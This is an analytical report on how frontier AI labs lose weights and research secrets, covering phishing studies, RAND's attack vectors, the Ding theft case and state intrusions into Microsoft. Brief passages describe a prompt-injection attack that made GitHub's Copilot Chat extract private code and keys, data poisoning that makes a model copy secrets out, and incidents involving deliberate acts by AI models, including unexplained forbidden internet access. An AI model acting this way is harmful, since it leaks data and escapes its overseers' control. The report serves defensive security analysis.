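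For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar's group then asked 256 Python developers to complete encryption tasks, each using one of five software libraries. Simpler libraries helped, but only if they came with good documentation and examples. In about a fifth of the solutions that worked, the developer believed the code was secure when it was not, and so had no reason to ask for a review.

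People also tend to leave out security if nobody asks for it. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues had 20 computer science students build a website's user registration system. None of the students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords safely, although some knew how. They were students in a laboratory with no real users to protect, so professionals may do better, but the result agrees with the other two studies.

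An AI research group at Microsoft had the same problem when a link it shared exposed a whole storage account. A sharing tool set up once to offer a single read-only folder by default would have been a more reliable safeguard than a lecture on careful sharing, which would have had to work on every researcher every time.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of these phishing experiments took place at a frontier AI company, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold for firms of specialised IT workers, such as software companies. There is little evidence that AI researchers are harder to fool than hospital staff. In the company study, office workers who used computers all day, including IT staff, fell for the emails about as often as people who rarely used one. Shop workers who used a single specialised program were the most vulnerable. But skilled users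 reported 22 per cent of the fake emails they received, about twice the rate of the people who rarely used computers.

The most successful email in the European study also imitated a message from a software tool. It claimed that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, which engineering teams use to track tasks, and 36 per cent of recipients fell for it. Only two of the 30 groups received it, probably fewer than a hundred people, so the exact rate is unreliable. Still, the result suggests that engineers, like other people, click on emails that look like part of their own work.

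The fake emails in the San Diego and company studies were also generic. An attacker who wants model weights can write to one researcher about that researcher's latest paper, and language models make such tailoring easy. In a survey reported in *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026), 44 per cent of security professionals said that an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year. That figure is uncertain because they can seldom be sure whether an AI system wrote a message. Nearly a quarter also said that their organisation left a second login step optional, a weakness that awareness training cannot make up for.

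Deadline pressure probably makes staff easier to phish. Reviewing earlier research, Hydari and colleagues report that multitasking and a heavy mental load severely impair people's ability to detect phishing. A researcher watching an expensive training run at midnight is under that kind of load, and a message saying that the run has failed would be a natural lure. However, an AI company may have better login protection than a hospital, so a similar click rate could do less damage. The San Diego percentages are therefore a poor forecast for a frontier lab, but training has had a small effect in enough different workplaces that a lab should not expect to be an exception.

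The findings on rule-breaking probably apply to AI companies better than the click rates do. People break rules when security conflicts with their main task, and that conflict is likely to be sharper where a company can lose its lead through a week's delay. AI researchers also have more ways around a rule than most employees, since they can write their own scripts, create their own keys and move large files without help. Just as an office worker with too many passwords writes one down, a researcher who needs too many approvals may make another copy of the weights.

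## How research secrets leak, and what compartmentalisation does

Staff can leak a research secret in ordinary conversation because they already know it, and no limit on file transfers would prevent that. A researcher who breaks a rule to move model weights, by contrast, has to copy a very large file.

### Why a sentence is harder to guard than a terabyte

Suppose a lab discovers that its models learn faster if training starts with short texts and ends with long ones. A sentence describing this discovery takes up about 100 bytes, and a one-terabyte file is ten billion times as large. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, sending the file would take more than eleven days, and someone may notice in that time. Sending the sentence would take a fraction of a millisecond, and any limit that lets staff send email would let it through.

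Staff also have to know a research secret to use it. Most people who work with a model only need to query it, but if the secret is to train on short texts first, everyone who prepares the training data needs to know that. RAND's second security level allows weights only on servers, not laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights that completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

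A lab may never find out that an insight has leaked. Copying a large file usually leaves a record, but a competitor that starts training on short texts first may have heard the idea or worked it out independently. Failed experiments are also secrets, because a competitor that hears an approach doesn't work can avoid trying it, and its products won't show where it got the information.

Some insights are too bulky to memorise. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so it would have to leak as files, as Claude Code's source code did. But the RAND team found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't assume that its most valuable secrets are the bulky ones.

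### What RAND asked its experts

The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to list the ways such secrets get out. Ten of its 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, could carry out each kind of attack. The team combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with similar scores for defences, to see where a security level was too weak or stricter than necessary.

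The resulting list has 44 "attack vectors", 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are drawing secrets out of people in conversation, former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place. The first five matter more for insights than for weights because people can see, hear or remember an insight.

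The experts judged several routes to be open even to amateurs (OC1), including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampering with the software a lab installs. According to the RAND team, these attacks succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side, and need little technical skill.

That explanation fits a leaked password better than an attack through the software supply chain. In December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, with a malicious package that took data from infected machines. A researcher who installed that version before anyone discovered the problem made no error, just as someone who runs software with a flaw that has no patch makes no error. The lab could still have reduced the risk by installing only versions it had already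 checked.

The scores have serious limits as a measure of risk. They measure whether an attack is feasible, not how often it happens. If every expert agrees that an amateur could use a leaked password, the attack scores 5 whether it happens every week or once in ten years. Because the question is yes-or-no, an attack that is barely possible also gets the same answer as an easy one.

With only 20 people on the panel, one changed answer would move an attack's score by 0.2, assuming all of them rated it and the conversion was linear. A 16 to 4 vote would give a score of 4.2, but the score for the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.3 to 4.8, even if the panel were a random sample of experts.

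The panel, which was not a random sample, had three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people) but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, and it rated human intelligence as the most serious threat. Background clearly influenced some answers. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, so outsiders cannot check how close the votes were. The study provides a useful list of routes that informed people consider open, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of leaks comes from error.

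### Talk, conferences and screens

Elicitation means drawing out information in a conversation that seems innocent. For example, a stranger at a conference reception might give a wrong explanation of why large training runs become unstable. A researcher who has spent months on the problem corrects the explanation and, in doing so, reveals how their lab deals with it. The researcher meant to help and may never realise that they gave away a secret. This is an enabling error if the stranger was collecting secrets, but a sole-cause error if the stranger was simply another researcher who later used the idea.

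AI researchers are probably more likely than most employees with secrets to reveal them in conversation. Their profession values open discussion, and the line between a protected detail and a publishable one is often unclear even to them. Slides and draft papers carry the same risk, since a talk about a published result invites questions about the unpublished method behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise attempts to draw out secrets at level 2, and reviewing papers, blog posts and social media profiles at level 4, though these reviews can't catch what staff say in conversation.

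Secrets can leak without a conversation, when someone sees a screen or whiteboard. In a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment cited in the RAND report, testers visited companies in eight countries and tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered sensitive information of any kind, much of which would be worthless to an AI competitor, but a diagram or a few lines of code may be all a competitor needs. Researchers also work on trains and in conference halls, where the company does not control who sits behind them. Privacy filters, covered windows and a rule about clearing whiteboards are cheap compared with the other measures on RAND's list.

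### Internal assistants and unapproved AI services

A company can also reveal a secret to its own staff through an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant can search all of the company's code so that it can give better answers. An engineer without access to the training team's code asks how to speed up a training run, and the assistant replies with the team's unpublished method. The access rules on the code still work, but the assistant has wider permissions than the engineer and passes on what it finds.

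A company can limit the assistant's searches to what the person asking may read, but an assistant trained on the restricted code could still reveal the method, because it may be in the model's weights. RAND's level 2 therefore requires a review before anyone uses sensitive insights as training data, and keeps any resulting model within the same security boundary as those insights.

Outsiders can also exploit such assistants. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract code and keys from private projects. The attack used prompt injection, which means placing instructions for the assistant in text that it reads.

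Staff who use outside AI services may give away secrets more directly. An engineer stuck on a bug might paste the code into a chatbot through a personal account, which the employer can neither monitor nor delete. Verizon's 2026 report found that 67 per cent of people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. That was slightly lower than a year earlier, but the share of employees who regularly used AI, with or without permission, had risen from 15 to 45 per cent.

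Verizon also examined records from data-loss prevention software, which checks what leaves a company's devices. Use of unapproved AI services had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in those records, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Staff submitted source code more often than any other type of data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent of the violations, or about 27,000 events if that percentage refers to all 858,440 events in Verizon's chart.

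These uploads broke company policy, but most of them probably did no harm. For a secret to reach a competitor, the service's staff would have to read it, the service would have to train a model on it, or a thief would have to steal the stored chats, as happened to some of Notion's users through Fireworks. AI companies have a particular reason to worry, because the chatbot may belong to a direct competitor. If an engineer at one lab pastes training code into another lab's product, the code ends up on the competitor's servers, and only the competitor's own rules limit what happens to it. But frontier labs can give their staff a good assistant of their own, which removes the main reason to use someone else's.

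### Departing staff and the Ding case

When researchers change employers, they take their knowledge with them. Suppose a researcher joins a competitor, brings no files and suggests in the first week that training should start with short texts. If the researcher thinks this is common knowledge, the leak is an error of the type Reason calls a mistake. If the researcher knows it is secret and wants to impress the new employer, the leak is closer to theft. The former employer would see the same result in both cases and might struggle to prove either.

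Intent is clearer when someone copies files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own AI company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

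The documents covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, including chip designs. Much of this is engineering rather than training technique, so only part of it would count as algorithmic insight under RAND's definition.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government,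 which the espionage charges required prosecutors to prove.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's October report, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on an investment firm and its funds.

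This was an unsophisticated theft rather than an error. The ruling called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case shows that an attack may succeed even when the attacker is unskilled and the person who holds the secret makes no mistake.

Several weaknesses probably helped Ding. He uploaded files for about eleven months without anyone stopping him. Either no system checked uploads to personal accounts, the system missed these, or nobody acted on its warnings. The uploads went to Google's own cloud service, so the traffic may have looked ordinary. Google apparently did not know about his work for other companies. Checking his accounts when he resigned would have been too late, because he had already moved the files twice.

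RAND's level 3 includes two measures aimed at such copying. Labels on sensitive files can block transfers to unapproved cloud storage, and monitoring software can flag an employee who starts collecting unusual amounts of material. Level 4 also requires employees to report outside relationships that might create a conflict of interest. None of these measures would prevent someone from remembering what they had read, so how much each person reads also matters.

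### What each level of compartmentalisation requires

Compartmentalisation means that each person and device holds only the information the work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company whose training team has a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr Chen, on another team, chooses training data and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data, but she does not need the recipe itself.

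| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder with her access can reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe, which is also on her laptop |
| 1 | She opens the recipe herself, as any employee can | The recipe and other teams' secrets |
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
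| 3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the technique, and a monitoring system logs the transfer | The same, but repeated requests to other teams raise an alert |
| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, even with control of all her team's servers, because each team's data has separate encryption keys |
| 5 | Two people carry the summary between shielded buildings, and she does not know who works on the recipe | The same, with no network between the teams |

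Moving from level 1 to level 2 brings the largest gain, because the intruder loses access to the recipe. This step requires team leads to share less by default and permissions to match, but no new technology. The later levels mainly make the boundary harder to cross for a determined thief or a spy on the staff. They also help the company trace leaks. At level 4, for example, different groups may receive slightly different versions of a secret document, so the company can tell which group a leaked copy came from. This is risky for a training recipe, since a team that relies on an altered version could waste an expensive run.

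### Which leaks it stops

Compartmentalisation reduces accidental leaks by limiting the number of people who can cause them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking it by mistake in a given year, independently of the others. By the same formula as for phishing clicks, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63 per cent if 500 people know the secret and about 5 per cent if 25 do.

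The real benefit would be smaller. The 25 are likely to be the specialists, who give the most talks and know the most people at other labs, so they are probably more likely than average to leak the secret. A spy who wants it will also concentrate on them.

Compartmentalisation works well against a stolen password, an open folder, a misdirected document or a chat pasted into an outside service, if the mistake happens outside the compartment. It also limits what a departing employee can remember. Ding would still have had access to whatever his job required, but a colleague with different duties would have known little of it.

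Compartmentalisation does not prevent careless talk by people inside the compartment. It may also fail to protect the shortest secrets, because a summary can reveal them. If Dr Chen learns that the recipe works best when short texts are plentiful early in training, she may guess the rest. RAND's scenario assumes that the training team can describe how the recipe depends on data without revealing the technique. That is plausible for a complicated recipe, but much less so for an insight that fits in a sentence.

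### The cost to research

RAND judges that its first two security levels cost little, and many AI companies may already meet them. At level 3, staff start to notice the constraints. Level 4 disconnects production networks from the internet, bans outside AI coding assistants and restricts foreign travel. At level 5, researchers cannot work on the secrets remotely and might have to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

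Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much slower research would become, so a lab has to make its own guess. If the rules slowed research by a tenth, after a year the lab would be about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. A lab with a three-month lead would have given up more than a third of that lead to protect it. That might be worthwhile for a secret that stays valuable for years, but not for one that competitors will discover within weeks. This is a reason to choose a level for each secret instead of one for the whole company.

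Some of the slowdown would come from waiting, such as the days between Dr Chen's question and the answer, and some from repeated work, such as one team running an experiment that another has already seen fail. AI research often depends on combining ideas from several areas, and RAND expects particular difficulty at level 5, where nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Slow approvals also tempt staff to break the rules, in this case by settling the matter in a private chat.

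Compartmentalisation is especially likely to hinder safety work. A researcher studying why a model behaves deceptively may need to know how the company trained it, which could be the company's most restricted information. Teams also have to pass warnings to each other. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw signs of forbidden internet access that leaders did not understand in July. Nothing suggests that secrecy rules caused this, but such rules would add barriers to sharing warnings. A company could give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment, but they would then be the most valuable people for a spy to recruit. Level 5 would also forbid this arrangement for the top secrets.

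Secrecy could also reduce the sharing of safety findings between companies. Suppose a lab finds that a certain training method teaches models to hide their reasoning. Other labs would benefit from the warning, but publishing it would reveal that the lab had tried the method and perhaps why. A reviewer whose job is to prevent leaks has a strong reason to delay such a paper, and the people who would benefit from it have no say in the decision. A lab can reduce this problem by letting someone responsible for safety overrule the reviewer, and by deciding in advance which kinds of finding it will share even if doing so narrows its lead.

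## Whether state attackers need staff mistakes

A company whose staff never made a mistake could still lose its weights to a foreign state. An intelligence service can use software flaws that nobody else knows about, recruit an employee, tamper with hardware or send someone into the building. Frontier weights are valuable enough to justify that effort, so the claim that ordinary mistakes are the main danger is weakest when the attacker is a state.

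### Routes that need no mistake

In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. RAND's descriptions allow a rough sorting by whether each depends on a mistake by the company's staff, though RAND did not sort them this way itself. As before, a forgotten patch counts as a mistake, but a flaw with no patch does not.

| RAND's category | Usually need a mistake | Can work either way | Need no mistake | Example that needs none |
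|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 1 | 0 | 3 | A flaw unknown to the software's maker |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Undermining access control | 0 | 0 | 4 | A backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| AI-specific attacks | 0 | 0 | 5 | Training a copy on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 0 | 1 | 2 | Working out a key from a chip's emissions |
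| Physical access | 1 | 2 | 4 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 0 | 0 | 3 | A malicious update from a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 1 | 4 | A trained agent who applies for a job |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 25 | |

Some of these placements are debatable. A flaw in login software that the company wrote is somebody's mistake in one sense, and a recruiter may trick an employee who thinks the request is harmless. But reclassifying five of the 25 routes as needing a mistake would still leave a majority that do not. The count gives a military takeover of a data centre the same weight as phishing, so it does not measure how often attackers use each route.

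RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 routes infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Even if all eight are among the 25 routes that need no staff mistake, the other 17 give a weaker attacker at least some chance of success. These ratings are for the most capable attacker in each class, against an average technology company with only basic defences.

Zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered, are the best-known example. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million each. At the top price, the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would buy four, and the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation would buy 400. States can also find zero-days themselves or require others by law to report them. China requires people who discover a flaw to tell the government before they tell the maker. A zero-day can also stay useful for a long time. In an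 earlier RAND study, the median time before an outsider found the same flaw was five years.

The number of zero-days matters as well. An attacker with two may get past the first layer of defence and set off an alarm at the next, while an attacker with 50 can probably disable the alarm.

Operation Triangulation used four zero-days to put spyware on iPhones belonging to staff at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The attack arrived as a hidden message that the owner did not have to open, so phishing training would not have helped. According to Practical 365, each flaw was worth millions of dollars and such a combination is probably rare.

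Many people overlook that state recruiters can hide which country they work for, or that they work for a country at all, according to RAND. A recruiter might pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or as a safety activist to one who thinks progress is too fast. States can also train agents years in advance and have them apply for jobs wherever they turn out to be useful.

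Physical attacks can be cheap. RAND found a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A state can anonymously hire local criminals to plant one, at little risk to itself. Disconnecting a network from the internet gives limited protection, because people still carry files in and out. RAND cites 17 families of malware that reached such networks on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states.

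### Storm-0558

A state with all these options may still prefer an easy one. Zero-days are expensive to find, and each use gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw and fix it. Two intrusions into Microsoft show how much a state group can achieve when the victim has left a security task undone.

When a user logs in to Microsoft's online email, Microsoft issues a token that proves who the user is and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. In 2023 Storm-0558, an espionage group tied to the Chinese government, had such a key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US body that investigated major security incidents.

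Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. Staff rarely replaced keys of this type, and did so by hand. In 2021, after a major outage linked to a manual replacement, Microsoft stopped replacing them entirely. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this, and it had no automatic system to alert the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

A consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes. It did because Microsoft had begun to list the keys for consumer and business accounts in one place without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Its business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft did not know about this flaw, which, together with the key, gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on the service.

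The group read mail at 22 organisations in May and June 2023 and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department did because it had paid for extra logs and written its own rule for spotting unusual access to mailboxes.

Nobody outside Storm-0558 knows how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it publicly favoured one, that the key had ended up in a crash report, although it had found no such report. It did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion. Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network without detecting the compromise, and the group used that access to enter the network in 2021. Microsoft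 has no direct evidence that the group took the key then.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of errors. Few of these were slips or lapses by individual staff. Managers chose to stop replacing keys after the outage, the missing alert was a latent condition in Reason's sense, and the token flaw was a fault in Microsoft's code. Failing to check the engineer's device was an omission, but it may have been unrelated to the theft of the key. The case is better evidence that states exploit poor maintenance than that they exploit careless employees.

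If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the forged tokens of 2023 would not have worked. The group that forged them might still have found another way to the emails. Researchers link the group to attacks on login systems going back to 2009, and as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, it began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes.

### Midnight Blizzard and SolarWinds

Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft's systems by guessing a password. Microsoft (2024) describes the attack as a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. To avoid detection, the group made only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts and sent them through ordinary home internet connections. One guess worked on an old test account that did not require a second login step.

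The group used the test account, which should not have led to anything valuable, to find an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more applications, used the old one to give them permission to read mailboxes, and then read Microsoft's corporate email. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group also reached source code and internal systems.

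This case fits the claim about human error much better than Storm-0558 does. The group was skilled at hiding, but it depended on a guessable password, a missing second login step and permissions that nobody had removed. Microsoft says its current rules would require the second login step. An AI company could easily have a similar weakness, such as a forgotten test account that can still read files on a training cluster.

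The same group has also broken into organisations that made no comparable mistake. The US government blames it for the SolarWinds attack, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack*. In that attack, discovered in 2020, the hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and thousands of customers installed it. RAND says the attack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence.

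Someone at SolarWinds may have made a mistake, but its customers followed standard security advice by installing a genuine update from their supplier. Customers that neglected their updates would have been safer. So Midnight Blizzard does not need a weak password to break in, and it presumably guesses passwords because this so often works.

States probably rely on mistakes less than public cases suggest. Attacks that use unknown flaws are harder to detect, and even Storm-0558 might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the State Department had not bought extra logs. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

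Removing staff mistakes still makes a state's work more expensive. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, too many to use several expensive flaws on each. But a state that already owns a suitable flaw pays far less to use it again, and frontier weights may be one of the few targets it would consider worth the expense.

### What AI changes

When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find it, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic tested how well its Mythos Preview model could do it alone. From 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, the model built eight working exploits, programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control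 of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models also succeeded with their safeguards off, but less often.

Weaker attackers can now do some of this cheaply. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each, which is the whole budget of an OC1 attacker. The fixes were public but not yet in a version users could install, so even the most diligent IT department could not have applied them in time. The victim did have to click once, so a cautious user might still have avoided the attack.

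Restricting the best closed models delays such uses only briefly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On one test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

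Criminals have also begun to use AI for this work. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A criminal group had found how to bypass the second login step in a popular administration tool and planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but errors in the group's code probably hindered the plan. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google discovered an AI system designed to analyse patches and produce exploits from them.

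These attacks make late patching more dangerous, but they also expose companies that patch promptly. Suppose attackers once needed 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit and now need one (both figures are invented). A company that takes 43 days to install the patch, the median for a full fix in Verizon's latest data, goes from 13 days of exposure to 42. A company that takes a week goes from no exposure to six days. Few people would call taking a week a mistake, since an untested patch can break a training cluster.

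AI also gives attackers more ways in before a patch exists. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's account of AI agents finding a flaw before the public patch was available, given only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI has measurably affected how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Software makers can use the same tools to find flaws first, which may eventually leave fewer for attackers to find, but an AI company still has to install each fix.

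How much AI helps attackers find other mistakes depends on how hard those mistakes were to find before. Programs could already spot a key on GitHub within seconds of its upload, so AI adds little there. It probably matters more for weaknesses like the ones Midnight Blizzard used. Finding an old application with too many permissions takes patience and some understanding of the system, and an AI agent can do that work across thousands of applications.

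AI therefore makes each staff mistake more damaging, but it probably also reduces the share of break-ins that depend on one. That reduction should be largest for criminals and other attackers who previously could not afford unknown flaws, and smaller for leading states, which already had plenty.

### Which attackers the claim fits

The claim that attackers need staff mistakes fits OC1 and OC2 best. At RAND's prices, an OC2 attacker's entire $10,000 budget would buy one of the cheapest zero-days, so these attackers have mostly had to look for leaked keys, open folders and weak passwords. Cheap AI-built exploits make them less dependent on such mistakes. But an attacker who controls one employee's browser still has much to do before copying the weights, and an amateur would probably need somebody's mistake to finish the job.

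The claim fits the outside criminals in OC3 fairly well, though less well than it used to. Live in the Future (2026), summarising Google's review of 2025, reports that researchers attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated groups that year, equalling the previous record. The claim does not fit the other group in OC3, employees who use their own access to steal.

Some OC4 attackers get in through staff mistakes, but preventing those mistakes would not reliably keep them out. Fixing old accounts and unused permissions would have closed the route Midnight Blizzard took into Microsoft. It would not have stopped the compromised SolarWinds update, and a persistent group can switch methods, as Storm-0558 did within days.

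An OC5 operation does not need staff mistakes. It will use a forgotten password if it finds one, because this saves time and keeps better tools in reserve. Otherwise, it can exploit security flaws, recruit an insider or go through a supplier.

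## Estimating error's share of the risk at a frontier lab

Nobody has measured how much of the risk to a frontier lab comes from staff mistakes. An estimate has to combine a limited public record, a figure from breaches at ordinary companies, and a guess about what attackers would do if staff stopped making mistakes.

### The record on stolen weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including the breach of Microsoft's email.

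The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu do not contradict this finding, because in both cases someone who had received the weights with permission passed them on. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, says Meta gave LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it openly anyway, and that Mistral was also fairly relaxed about its model. So neither leak is good evidence of what would happen to a company trying hard to keep its weights.

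The breaches at Fireworks AI came after the review's cut-off date. Fireworks has confirmed that intruders reached customers' "incomplete models", so it is no longer safe to say that criminals have never accessed unpublished weights. The review's finding still seems to hold for closed frontier models, though 杨 reports that the investigation was still under way in November and might find more affected data.

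This record does not show that theft is rare. Suppose five companies each held weights worth stealing for three years, or 15 company-years. If each company suffered one theft every five years on average, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no thefts in that period. So even if every theft became public, a record with no thefts could not firmly rule out a rate that high. If only one theft in four became public, the same record could not firmly rule out four thefts per company every five years.

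### Sorting the incidents

A count of incidents at AI companies should also include a mistake at OpenAI and a break-in at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Miller reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex briefly offered GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models to some paying users because an internal menu had gone live by accident. At Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the criminal group Lapsus$ got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The people who used Mythos without permission drew on information from that breach.

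The table covers AI developers and companies that handle their models or data.

| Incident | Asset exposed | Sole-cause error | Enabling error | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website files | Drafts, including one on an unreleased model | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Code releases | Source code | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's Codex menu | Brief use of unreleased models | Yes | No | No |
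| Microsoft's storage link | Backups, messages, keys | Yes | No | None known |
| DeepSeek's database | Users' chats, keys | Yes | No | None known |
| xAI's key | Use of private models | No | Yes | None known |
| Unnamed AI company's key | Access to about 1,000 private models | No | Yes | None known |
| Cursor | Source code, session records, keys | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Email, source code | No | Yes | Yes |
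| Anthropic's security tests | Other companies' data | No | Yes | Yes, by AI models |
| Claude Mythos | Use of a restricted model | No | Probably | Yes |
| Storm-0558 at Microsoft | Customers' email | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Internal datasets, credentials | No | Unclear | Yes, by AI models |
| Fireworks AI | Customers' keys, datasets, incomplete models | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Mercor | Personal data, possibly AI companies' data | No | Unclear | Yes |
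| LLaMA | Weights | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Miqu | Weights | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Linwei Ding at Google | Documents on hardware and software for training | No | None known | Yes |

Staff error played a part in 11 of the 18 incidents (61 per cent), counting the one probable case. A person or an AI model acted deliberately in 11 incidents too, and four involved both error and deliberate action. If all six unclear cases involved an error, error's share would rise to 94 per cent.

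The match between 61 per cent and Verizon's 62 per cent for the human element is a coincidence. Verizon defines its category differently, and adding or removing a few rows would change the AI companies' figure. Several rows are exposures with no known harm, so the 61 per cent figure is not yet a share of losses.

The role of error depends heavily on the asset. Outsiders are known to have reached weights in three cases (LLaMA, Miqu and Fireworks), and staff error has not been established as the cause of any of them. A mistake exposed weights at the unnamed company, but no one is reported to have taken them. Six incidents exposed a company's own code, internal documents or research, and error contributed to all of them except Ding's theft.

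### Why the public record is skewed

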